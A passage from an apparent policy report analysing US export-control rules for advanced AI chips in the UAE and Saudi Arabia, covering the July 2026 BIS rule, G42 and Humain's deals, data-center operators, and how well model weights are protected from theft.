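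BIS could fill that gap with a much narrower control than the January rule. It is taking comments on the November rule until mid-January 2027. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use an existing holding category for newly controlled technology, where it could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. For the Gulf sites, controlling the transfer of covered weights to foreign hosts would protect against the worst outcome and leave American companies free to serve customers from their own machines. It would not stop a host from taking the weights by force or in secret.

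## Who may receive chips and run data centers in the UAE

US export controls no longer have a category for model weights, so the security of a model stored in Abu Dhabi depends heavily on who runs the servers. In May 2025 the Trump administration promised that American companies would run them. BIS left that promise out of its July 2026 rule, which names the parties in the UAE that may receive advanced chips without a license. The list includes G42 and the Emirati armed forces, and neither has to use an American operator.

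### What US officials promised in May 2025

The US-operator requirement dates from May 15, 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the Abu Dhabi campus. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers" and that customers across the region could buy cloud services under American management. The department's own description of a campus "built by G42 and operated in partnership with several US companies" was less definite, and could leave G42 running part of it.

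The department also reserved the campus's computing for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments would improve know-your-customer checks, which providers use to identify customers before renting them computing. The department did not say who would approve the other providers, or whether G42's cloud company, Core42, could be approved.

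The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* reported that Lutnick posted a looser version on X within days. Washington would authorize an advanced data center abroad only if it worked with "US government-approved Data Centre operators and cloud service providers". His six examples (Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business) were all American, but the US government could also approve a foreign operator.

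On June 4 Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that a new export rule was coming soon. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025), allies would get chips on condition that approved American companies ran them. Dress (2025), in *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says*, described the condition as American "oversight", which is a weaker requirement because a company can oversee a site that someone else runs. BIS issued its rule for the UAE thirteen months later and included neither condition.

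### "Trust but verify"

Lutnick was defending the deal against Democrats in Congress. Hours before the campus announcement, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer wrote that the plans "could undermine building the AI future in America". He and seven other Democratic senators then wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for guardrails to protect human rights and to keep American technology from passing through the Gulf to Russia and China. In the letter, which Senate Democrats published, they also argued that chips were scarce, that Nvidia's newest processors were backlogged until the end of 2025, and that the Gulf orders would probably push American customers further back in the queue.

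David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the opposite view. He accepted that keeping chips from China was an important goal but called it "easily addressed" with a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach. He pointed out that AI hardware is large and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase".

Sacks was right about the hardware, since an inspector can count server racks and a missing one is hard to hide. But his argument does not cover rented access or copied weights, because neither involves moving hardware. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan mentioned guarantees against "unauthorised access" but did not describe them.

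Someone must also be required to carry out verification. On the day of the campus announcement, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), the bill would make Commerce require location checks on advanced chips and make chipmakers report diversion. The July 2026 rule for the UAE contains neither requirement.

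### An agreement that neither government appears to have published

The campus was part of an agreement between the two governments, and only summaries of it are public. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same four short paragraphs, titled *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The governments agreed on "joint commitments" and planned to set up a working group within 30 days. The first 1-gigawatt data center was to meet "robust US security standards", which neither government named in the summary.

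The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) adds that the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against diversion. The official statements did not mention larger chip allowances, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, although sources had told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

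The framework's wording, which determines whether it binds the two governments, is not public. The White House said both sides had signed an agreement, which suggests more than a statement of intent, but governments also sign documents that create no legal duties. Even a binding agreement would not by itself bind OpenAI, Oracle or G42, whose obligations come from licenses, regulations and contracts.

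BIS could have turned the framework's terms into regulations in July 2026, but it copied none of the security terms into its new rule, which it described as "consistent with" the framework. The only framework terms that its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), singled out were the UAE's reaffirmed investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

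The US-UAE AI working group first met on March 26, 2026, ten months after the governments announced it, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). The United States was still promising continued access to chips only "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards while keeping the UAE's "sovereign decision-making", which would be hard to reconcile with giving an American operator the final say over an Emirati data center.

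### The licenses of 2025 went to American companies first

Until July 2026, BIS had to license each company's chips for the UAE. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) reported in early November that Microsoft had received the first such licenses of Trump's second term. Microsoft was about to run out of computing capacity in the country, and the licenses nearly tripled it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's efforts to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements were groundwork for other American cloud companies, and that G42 was still waiting.

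Oracle also received approval before G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Smith told reporters that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions", which are not public. The order of approvals was consistent with Lutnick's promise, since the first chips went to American companies that run their own data centers.

BIS departed from this pattern later in November, when it licensed G42 to receive up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Saudi company Humain received the same allowance. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier discussions. Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales and reportedly approved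 them only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

It is unknown whether those requirements included a US operator. If they did not, BIS had dropped the requirement for a US operator by November 2025 for any data center that G42 ran for itself.

Deliveries were slow. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia shipments had arrived, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He probably meant the first shipments under G42's license, because Microsoft was already shipping chips to the UAE in 2025. The UAE Embassy promised in *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026) that more were on the way. By July, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security.

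### What the July 2026 rule permits

The BIS rule took effect on July 10, 2026, without a public comment period, which export control law did not require. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and its own trade controls.

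BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods they can receive without a license. It removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile proliferation, and added it to Country Group A:5, which includes the closest US export control partners. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology for the Emirati government and G42. However, Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) says that the rule widens the use of exceptions but leaves the underlying license requirements in place.

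BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for advanced chips going to other A:5 countries, but it kept enforcing it for the UAE. It then exempted approved recipients, which it named in a new list, Supplement No. 8. Advanced chips going to an unlisted company in Dubai still require a license.

The list also covers License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters ship many other sensitive goods without an individual license if they meet certain conditions and keep records.

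| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips and servers | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No license needed | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No license needed | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license needed | Yes | None |
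| MGX | License needed, with a promise of favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | License needed | No | Not applicable |

The approval of the armed forces departs furthest from what Lutnick described in May 2025, when the computing was for American cloud companies and approved providers. Under the July rule, the Emirati military can buy any number of the most advanced chips, with no end date, and run them itself. However, BIS excluded state-owned corporations and contractors working for government agencies, so a listed ministry's approval does not cover companies it owns or hires.

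The eight American companies are the group closest to the original promise. BIS extended their approval to their subsidiaries and allowed them to use STA to import equipment for building data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras for security. STA's conditions apply to that equipment but not to chips. Listed parties receive chips without a license or a license exception, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

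Anthropic, SoftBank and Khazna, the G42 company that builds Microsoft's data centers, have an interest in the Gulf sites but are not on the list. BIS extended approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies, so Khazna probably needs its own approval to receive chips. A landlord that supplies only buildings and power would not need approval.

Any company can ask BIS to add it. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS does not have to involve the Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in reviewing export licenses. For STA, BIS promised to weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record, but stated no separate test for chips.

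### MGX and the controls that remain

The rule mentions the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX in one sentence, where BIS writes that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The sentence is in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the regulations, so BIS can change its mind. MGX is also treated more strictly than G42, because an MGX license can still carry security conditions.

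The sentence drew criticism because it might benefit MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance using a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A letter to Lutnick in August, published by the Senate Banking Committee, raised the broader objection that some Emirati entities had gained license-free chips even though Commerce's own staff had reportedly warned that the technology could end up in China.

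BIS still applies Part 744 of the export regulations to every recipient, including those listed in Supplement No. 8. Part 744 requires licenses based on who will use an item and for what purpose. It includes the Entity List and the license requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' offices abroad, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addresses. G42 therefore needs a license to pass its chips to a Chinese company's Dubai office.

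But a listed company can transfer chips to another listed recipient without a license, as long as all end users are also listed. The rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports. Oracle could transfer a hall of servers to G42, or G42 could transfer one to the armed forces, without BIS's permission. The export rules on chips would therefore not stop an American company that runs a site today from giving up that role.

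### The US-operator requirement is not in the rule

The 2025 promises fared as follows in the July 2026 rule.

| Promise or proposal in 2025 | What the July 2026 rule contains |
|---|---|
| American companies operate the data centers | No condition on who operates them |
| Computing reserved for US hyperscalers and approved providers | A list of chip recipients that includes the UAE's armed forces |
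| Better checks on customers | No duty to check customers |
| "Robust US security standards" | No security standard |
| Protection against diversion | The list of approved end users, and the part 744 controls |
| A reported limit of 500,000 chips a year | No limit on numbers |

The rule does not contain the word "weights". BIS referred to "secure access by trusted entities" only in its explanation of the rule, and it mentioned security equipment as a category of goods that companies may import. The January 2025 export rule required approved data-center operators to meet a list of security standards. When BIS approved the G42 companies and the eight American companies in July 2026, it did not put equivalent requirements in the regulations.

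Lutnick's post on X is still defensible, because BIS has now approved G42 by name, making it literally a "US government-approved" company. His statement in the May 2025 release is defensible only if the unpublished framework or a private contract requires American operators. The Stargate UAE partners have announced that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, but they can change that business arrangement.

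In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged Lutnick to enforce strict security standards at AI data centers abroad and to bar Chinese entities and nationals from physical or remote access to them. The committee also wanted any limit set in total computing power, because the same number of chips provides more computing power each year. BIS adopted none of these proposals in the July rule.

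According to Just Security, the new rule also ended the conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China. Its analysis concludes that protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Outsiders cannot check which conditions lapsed, since the licenses are not public. The general point is still sound, because BIS would have put any requirement about weights in a license, and listed recipients no longer need one.

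Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, wrote on social media that the claim that security would slip "makes no sense and is inaccurate", The National reported. At the Aspen Security Forum, he said the company would keep the controls it had designed with help from the US government and Microsoft. G42 has a good reason to keep that promise for now, because its approval expires in April 2027 and it will want a clean record when BIS reconsiders. That reason would weaken if BIS made the approval permanent, and it does not apply to the armed forces, whose approval has no end date.

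### Whether a customer who rents chips is an "end user"

A shipment can go without a license only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and "all end users" are on the list. BIS's regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item. That definition fits a machine tool better than a cloud data center, where one company receives the chips and thousands of others use them.

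In November 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement for ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company. The approval for government agencies does not cover ADNOC because it is a state-owned corporation. If OpenAI imported chips to Abu Dhabi and used them to answer ADNOC's requests, the shipment would need a license only if ADNOC, and not just OpenAI, counted as an end user.

BIS more likely uses the narrower reading, because ADNOC would never receive a chip and, under BIS's older published opinions, remote use of software was not an export. The broader reading would also count everyone who sends a request to a model in Abu Dhabi, which would defeat the campus's stated purpose of serving people within 2,000 miles.

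A harder case is a customer that leases a whole cluster for a year, installs its own software and controls the machines. Anthropic, which is not on the list, would be in this position if it rented a hall from Core42 to run its own models. It would look much more like an end user than ADNOC does. BIS did not address in the rule whether such a customer counts as an end user. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check that every end user is on the list, not only the purchaser, but does not discuss renters.

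If the narrower reading is right, the list does little to control who rents computing in the UAE, so that control depends on other rules. One is BIS guidance from May 2025, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Under that guidance, a foreign company that trains AI models for Chinese parties can be added to the Entity List, even if it has broken no export rule, when those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November 2026 rule's limits on large-scale computing for Chinese companies address part of the concern Just Security raised in August, though they may not cover smaller rentals.

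### What it would mean for G42 to become a "U.S. company"

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. It wrote in its explanation of the rule that they will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, but it is April 6 in the published rule.

Under a note in the regulation, G42's approval "shall automatically expire" on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) overstates this clause by reporting that G42 must become American within nine months. The regulation does not contain the phrase "U.S. companies", and G42 could remain Emirati and apply to stay on the list, as any other company can. Becoming American would not be enough under the note, because BIS would still have to act before the deadline.

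BIS did not define the phrase, and export lawyers told EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might satisfy it by incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or putting its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board. BIS called the other eight companies "U.S.-headquartered", which is a different test, and G42 is headquartered in Abu Dhabi.

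These versions would affect weight security very differently. Incorporating in Delaware could leave the same managers and technicians in charge of the same machines. American majority owners could replace the managers, and a separate American-controlled unit could decide who has access to the servers. Under all three, the Emirati police could still reach the buildings.

Just Security cited a reported promise by Emirati officials that G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which suggests that the clause reflects a real negotiation. EnterpriseAM offered other explanations, including that Washington wanted a checkpoint in case technology reached China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. The checkpoint explanation fits the text best, because BIS included a way for G42 to stay approved without changing its ownership.

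G42 also has a commercial reason to resist a full change of ownership. It sells "sovereign AI", promising governments in the Middle East and Africa that they can use its computing while keeping legal and political control of their work. American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American status would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

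G42 was nonetheless considering selling some shares to American investors in July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority interest, without naming a buyer. In November G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements. No report up to the end of November 2026 announced a sale or a BIS decision to extend the approval.

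If the approval lapses, G42 and Core42 will need licenses for new chips again, and BIS could use those licenses to require an American operator or protection for model weights. The rule has no provision for chips that G42 received while it was approved. The lapse might have little effect on Stargate UAE, because OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no end date. The two companies could keep importing chips for the site without a license as long as G42 only builds and hosts it and is not an end user.

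## The Saudi terms and the Humain partnerships

Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to the July 2026 UAE rule. Anyone in the kingdom, including an American company, needs a license to receive advanced AI chips, so BIS can still set conditions on each purchase. But the two governments have published very little about those conditions. Nothing public suggests that American companies must run the Saudi sites, and the first customer Humain has named for its Red Sea campus is Dutch.

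### Humain's owners and how it pays for chips

Humain rents out computing power and develops AI products, including an Arabic-language model called Allam. It has had two owners since November 2026. According to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the oil company Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49% and plans to use Humain's services across its own operations, while the Public Investment Fund kept 51%. The Saudi state controls both owners, so Humain still has no independent shareholder.

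Humain is also seeking private money. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Before then, he plans to sign up customers, use their contracts to attract lenders and outside investors, and set up a separate fund to pay for chips. A chip in a Humain data center could therefore belong to Humain, the fund or a customer. The owner usually matters less to the security of model weights than the operator does, because a fund that never logs in to the machines cannot copy weights from them.

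Humain also plans to use a $10 billion venture capital fund to bring foreign AI companies into the kingdom. Amin said the fund would invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to establishing a workforce there. A developer that agreed to use the data centers would probably have to place weights in the kingdom. One that established a workforce instead could keep its weights elsewhere, but would need to decide what its Saudi staff could access.

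### Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco

Humain's first chip deals date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) listed up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips, and up to 500 megawatts of AMD equipment worth about $10 billion. Humain's agreement with Qualcomm for processors and AI chips was a non-binding memorandum. The analysts thought Humain's exact role had "yet to come into focus", since it was partly a cloud provider and partly a model developer.

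In October 2026, Nvidia and Humain announced a more specific plan for up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. It starts with 14 megawatts of Blackwell chips for Humain's own cloud service in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Another 70 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would follow from mid-2027, including 50 megawatts for an American client that Humain did not name. The Vera Rubin phase still depended on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

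Humain will own some of these chips itself. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes a state loan of up to 1.1 billion riyals (about $290 million) to buy and install chips that would draw about 25 megawatts. Amin said Humain was focused on "building and operating AI infrastructure at scale". A Saudi state company will therefore probably both own and operate the chips in Humain's own cloud. Those chips could run Allam, models whose weights are public, or models that customers bring.

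In August 2026 Humain and AMD launched "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for companies in oil and gas, finance and manufacturing that do not want to invest in large-scale infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). If the boxes are installed on customers' own premises, the weights of the models they run will be there too. That would be a poor place to keep a frontier model whose weights are secret, but the location doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download.

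Cisco took part in an expansion with AMD that month, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*. The network supplier matters for weight security because a remote thief has to send the file through the network. Buying from Cisco is some evidence that Humain is not relying on Huawei, but there could still be Chinese equipment elsewhere in the buildings or in the telecom lines outside.

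### Amazon, and a Dutch company at Oxagon

Amazon's agreement with Humain is for a $5 billion "AI Zone" that would run generative AI services on Amazon's cloud platform. Amazon's wider cloud project in the kingdom was due to launch in 2026. Amazon normally owns and runs its own cloud machines, and it sells access to models from several developers, including Anthropic. If it follows its usual practice, the AI Zone would have an American operator. Amazon could also bring the weights of another American company's model into the kingdom, if that company agreed and Amazon served the model there instead of sending requests abroad.

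The arrangement at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, is different. Humain and the Saudi infrastructure firm DataVolt are developing about 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus there, and DataVolt will own and operate the site. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts and is expected to install Nvidia-powered systems to serve its own customers worldwide, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Nebius expects to start in phases from the last quarter of 2027, while CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 for the facility.

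In this report's terms, DataVolt would be the host and Nebius the operator, with no American company in either role. Nebius's customers could include American AI developers, who would then depend on a Dutch company's controls over the machines and a Saudi company's controls over the building. Neither Humain nor Nebius has named any of those customers.

The table lists who would probably fill each role. Most entries are inferences, because the companies have announced megawatts and dollar amounts more often than responsibilities.

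| Partner | Owner of the chips | Operator | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Humain for part, possibly a fund or the US client for the rest | Humain for its own cloud, unclear for the US client's block | Humain's and its customers' |
| AMD and Cisco | Probably Humain, a company it part-owns, or the buyers of boxes | Unclear | Probably Humain's and its customers' |
| Qualcomm | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
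| Amazon | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon | Models sold through Amazon's cloud |
| Nebius | Probably Nebius | Nebius | Its customers' |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably Grok, xAI's own model |

### The security terms that Washington has published

The Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the government agreement, the Strategic AI Partnership, in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* lists the areas it covers as the supply of advanced chips, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. The article also describes building clusters in the kingdom to serve local, regional and global customers. None of the listed areas concerns security, the choice of operator or model weights, but it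 is unclear whether the memorandum itself deals with them.

Approval of chips for Humain followed on November 19, with the same ceiling as G42's, 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and the same "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department wrote in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that BIS and the companies had not yet settled all the details.

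Amin described the same decision on LinkedIn as "full export control approvals". The two accounts are compatible, since BIS can approve a sale and hold back shipments until the buyer meets the conditions. But Amin's post does not mention the conditions.

In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to publish the requirements, which it called a "vague mandate". It wanted clear public standards covering the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, so that chipmakers and data-center operators would know what to build. The department does not appear to have published them since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the conditions:

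- require an American operator for any of the chips
- limit who may rent them
- cover model weights at all
- let US officials inspect the sites without notice

Commerce could have published detailed security measures without describing any company's defenses, as RAND did for each of its security levels. The institute had asked for common standards. There are reasonable arguments for keeping some details secret, since a public list of the alarms and access rules at a particular data center would help an attacker.

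### Chinese equipment and Chinese customers

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is fairly well documented, but there appears to be no comparable outside account of Humain's equipment. Any promises Humain has made to BIS about Huawei or other Chinese suppliers are probably among the unpublished license conditions. Humain has an easier task than G42 did, since it was founded in 2025 and has had little time to accumulate Chinese hardware of its own. The risk lies more with its partners, such as the companies that supply its buildings and telecom links.

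US rules limit the Chinese customers Humain can take, whatever it has promised. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Under BIS's formula, an Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals fewer than 800 of those chips, a small number for an AI data center.

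Shipping chips to Saudi Arabia already requires a license, so the limit matters mostly after the chips arrive. The control also applies when a data center changes how it uses them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Humain began with no Chinese customers and later took on a large one, that change could require a new license.

BIS said in its explanation of the rule that the limit can also apply when a customer from another country uses the data center to train models for a Chinese company. This matters for a company like Nebius, which rents computing to others. Exporters must ask the data center how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly controls them. If the data center will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight.

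These checks are meant to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power, but they also give weights a little protection. A hostile customer on one group of servers might try to break into another customer's, which is why Patel and colleagues recommended isolating customers from each other. A Chinese company that rented a few hundred chips could stay below the threshold and still be using servers in the same building as a frontier model.

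### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

BIS has been enforcing its license requirement for advanced chips for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) placed Saudi Arabia in D:4, the missile group that the UAE left in July 2026. There is good evidence that Saudi Arabia remains subject to the requirement. Humain needed approval in November 2025, Hancock reported in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia did not yet have A:5 status, and The National reported the following month that Humain's Nvidia plans still depended on US export approvals.

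The November 2026 rule restored the formal license requirement for the D groups and extended it to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. In those five, it exempted shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. The exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Amazon can send advanced chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but not to one in Riyadh.

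One license can cover a large quantity of chips delivered over time, so Humain does not need a separate license for each shipment. Its 2025 approval works this way and covers up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents. But Humain hopes to have 3 gigawatts by 2030. The Middle East Institute estimated that one gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 chips, so Humain would need about 1.5 million, more than forty times the approved number.

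The October 2026 program may be too large for the approval. The first 6,000 Blackwell chips would leave room for 29,000 GB300 equivalents. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would exceed that if BIS counted each one as more than about 1.4 GB300s, which is likely because they are a more powerful generation. Humain may also have used part of the allowance earlier in 2026, and will probably need at least one more license before the Vera Rubin chips can arrive in mid-2027.

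No further license for Humain, or change to the first one, appears to have been announced in 2026. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing happened, since the 2025 approval became public only because Commerce chose to announce it.

### How the Saudi arrangement compares with the Emirati one

| Point | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agreement | Framework of May 2025, with a short summary published | Strategic AI Partnership of November 2025, with areas of cooperation published |
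| US-operator requirement | Promised by Commerce in May 2025, missing from the July 2026 rule | No known promise |
| Named security framework | G42's Regulated Technology Environment | None known for Humain |
| Chips for the main local AI company | No license until April 6, 2027 | License needed, with one approval known |
| Chips for American companies | No license for the eight on the list | License needed |
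| Chips for the armed forces | No license | License needed |
| Export control on model weights | None | None |

Saudi Arabia is under tighter legal control than the UAE, although the UAE's promises are better documented. Humain could lose its next license if it breaks a condition, which would hurt a company that has barely begun to buy what it needs. BIS has less leverage over G42 until April 2027 and hardly any over the Emirati armed forces. Tighter control could help protect model weights in Saudi Arabia, but BIS may not have set any requirements for them.

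Saudi Arabia would like the same treatment as the UAE. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo and also works at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". He thought a possible American majority could help both Humain and G42 keep their access to chips.

Humain's most recent sale, to Aramco, did not bring it closer to American majority ownership. Aramco now holds 49% and the Public Investment Fund 51%, so an American majority would require one or both of them to sell most of their shares. Another analyst, Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that, on a cautious reading, Humain might be struggling to attract any private money. If so, the sale reflects the company's finances more than its plans for Washington, and a G42-style deal is probably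 some way off.

### xAI's planned 500-megawatt site

xAI is the frontier developer with the largest announced plan in Saudi Arabia. It and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in November 2025. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, the site would hold about 250,000 chips, seven times the number in Humain's approval. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) still listed xAI among Humain's partners in September 2026.

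The xAI plan may not be firm yet. When Humain signed Nebius in October, EnterpriseAM called Nebius its first international anchor customer, although xAI had announced a site ten times as large eleven months earlier. xAI may not have signed a contract for its computing, or it may intend to own the equipment, in which case Humain would not count it as a tenant. xAI could also be the unnamed American client for 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips, but so could many other companies.

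xAI does not appear to have said publicly that Grok's weights will be stored in the kingdom, or how it would protect them. Yet it is hard to see what else the site would be for. Answering requests there would put full copies of Grok in the kingdom. Training there would be riskier still, because developers save the unfinished model at regular intervals, and a thief could take the newest version before its release. xAI could avoid the problem by running only models whose weights it has already published, such as Grok-1, but it would hardly need 500 megawatts for that.

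How well xAI could protect Grok depends on who runs the site. Patel and colleagues described four layers of protection for weights in Gulf data centers:

1. Cybersecurity, including separation between customers and tests by friendly hackers.
2. Hardware controls, such as secure storage that customers' software cannot touch and limits on how fast data can leave.
3. Physical security, with cameras and unannounced inspections.
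4. Safeguards against insiders, including background checks and training.

If xAI ran its own machines in a rented building, it could handle the first two layers itself and choose its own staff. It would still share the third with its host, which would control the land, the power and probably the outer guards. If Humain ran the machines and xAI only supplied the model, xAI would have to trust Humain's technicians with all four layers. Encryption like that in Anthropic's design would reduce the trust required, but xAI would have to ensure that Humain could not obtain the keys.

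The chip license is Washington's best opportunity to settle these questions. BIS could withhold approval until xAI or Humain showed who would have access to the weights and where the keys would be. It could not do the same in Abu Dhabi, where xAI is on the approved list and needs no license for its chips. Strict Saudi license terms would therefore give xAI a reason to build in the UAE instead, where it could run the same model without conditions from BIS.

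## G42's controlled computing environment and what it protects

G42 has described its security framework several times, whereas Humain has no known framework. The Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), as G42 calls it, is a set of physical, staffing and computer controls for American chips. The published controls would make it hard to divert those chips and would stop some thieves from copying model weights. But G42 runs the controls itself, so they offer little protection if G42 or the Emirati government wants the weights. No published description of the RTE mentions the two measures that would protect weights most, which are encrypting data while the chips process it and limiting outgoing network traffic.

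### Who vouches for the environment

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, traced the RTE's design to the 2024 assurance agreement, The National reported. When G42 received its chip license in November 2025, it announced that the RTE would govern how it deployed the chips, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* reports that G42 had obtained approval for the RTE under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

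BIS does not appear to have publicly confirmed that approval. Commerce announced security and reporting requirements for the license without naming the RTE, and BIS did not name it in its July 2026 Federal Register rule.

The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal gave the fullest endorsement of the RTE in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). It described the RTE as validated by the US government and wrote that BIS had referred to it as a model for future license conditions. The firm also disclosed that its team had helped design and implement the RTE while working at another firm, so the team knows the RTE well but is partly judging its own work.

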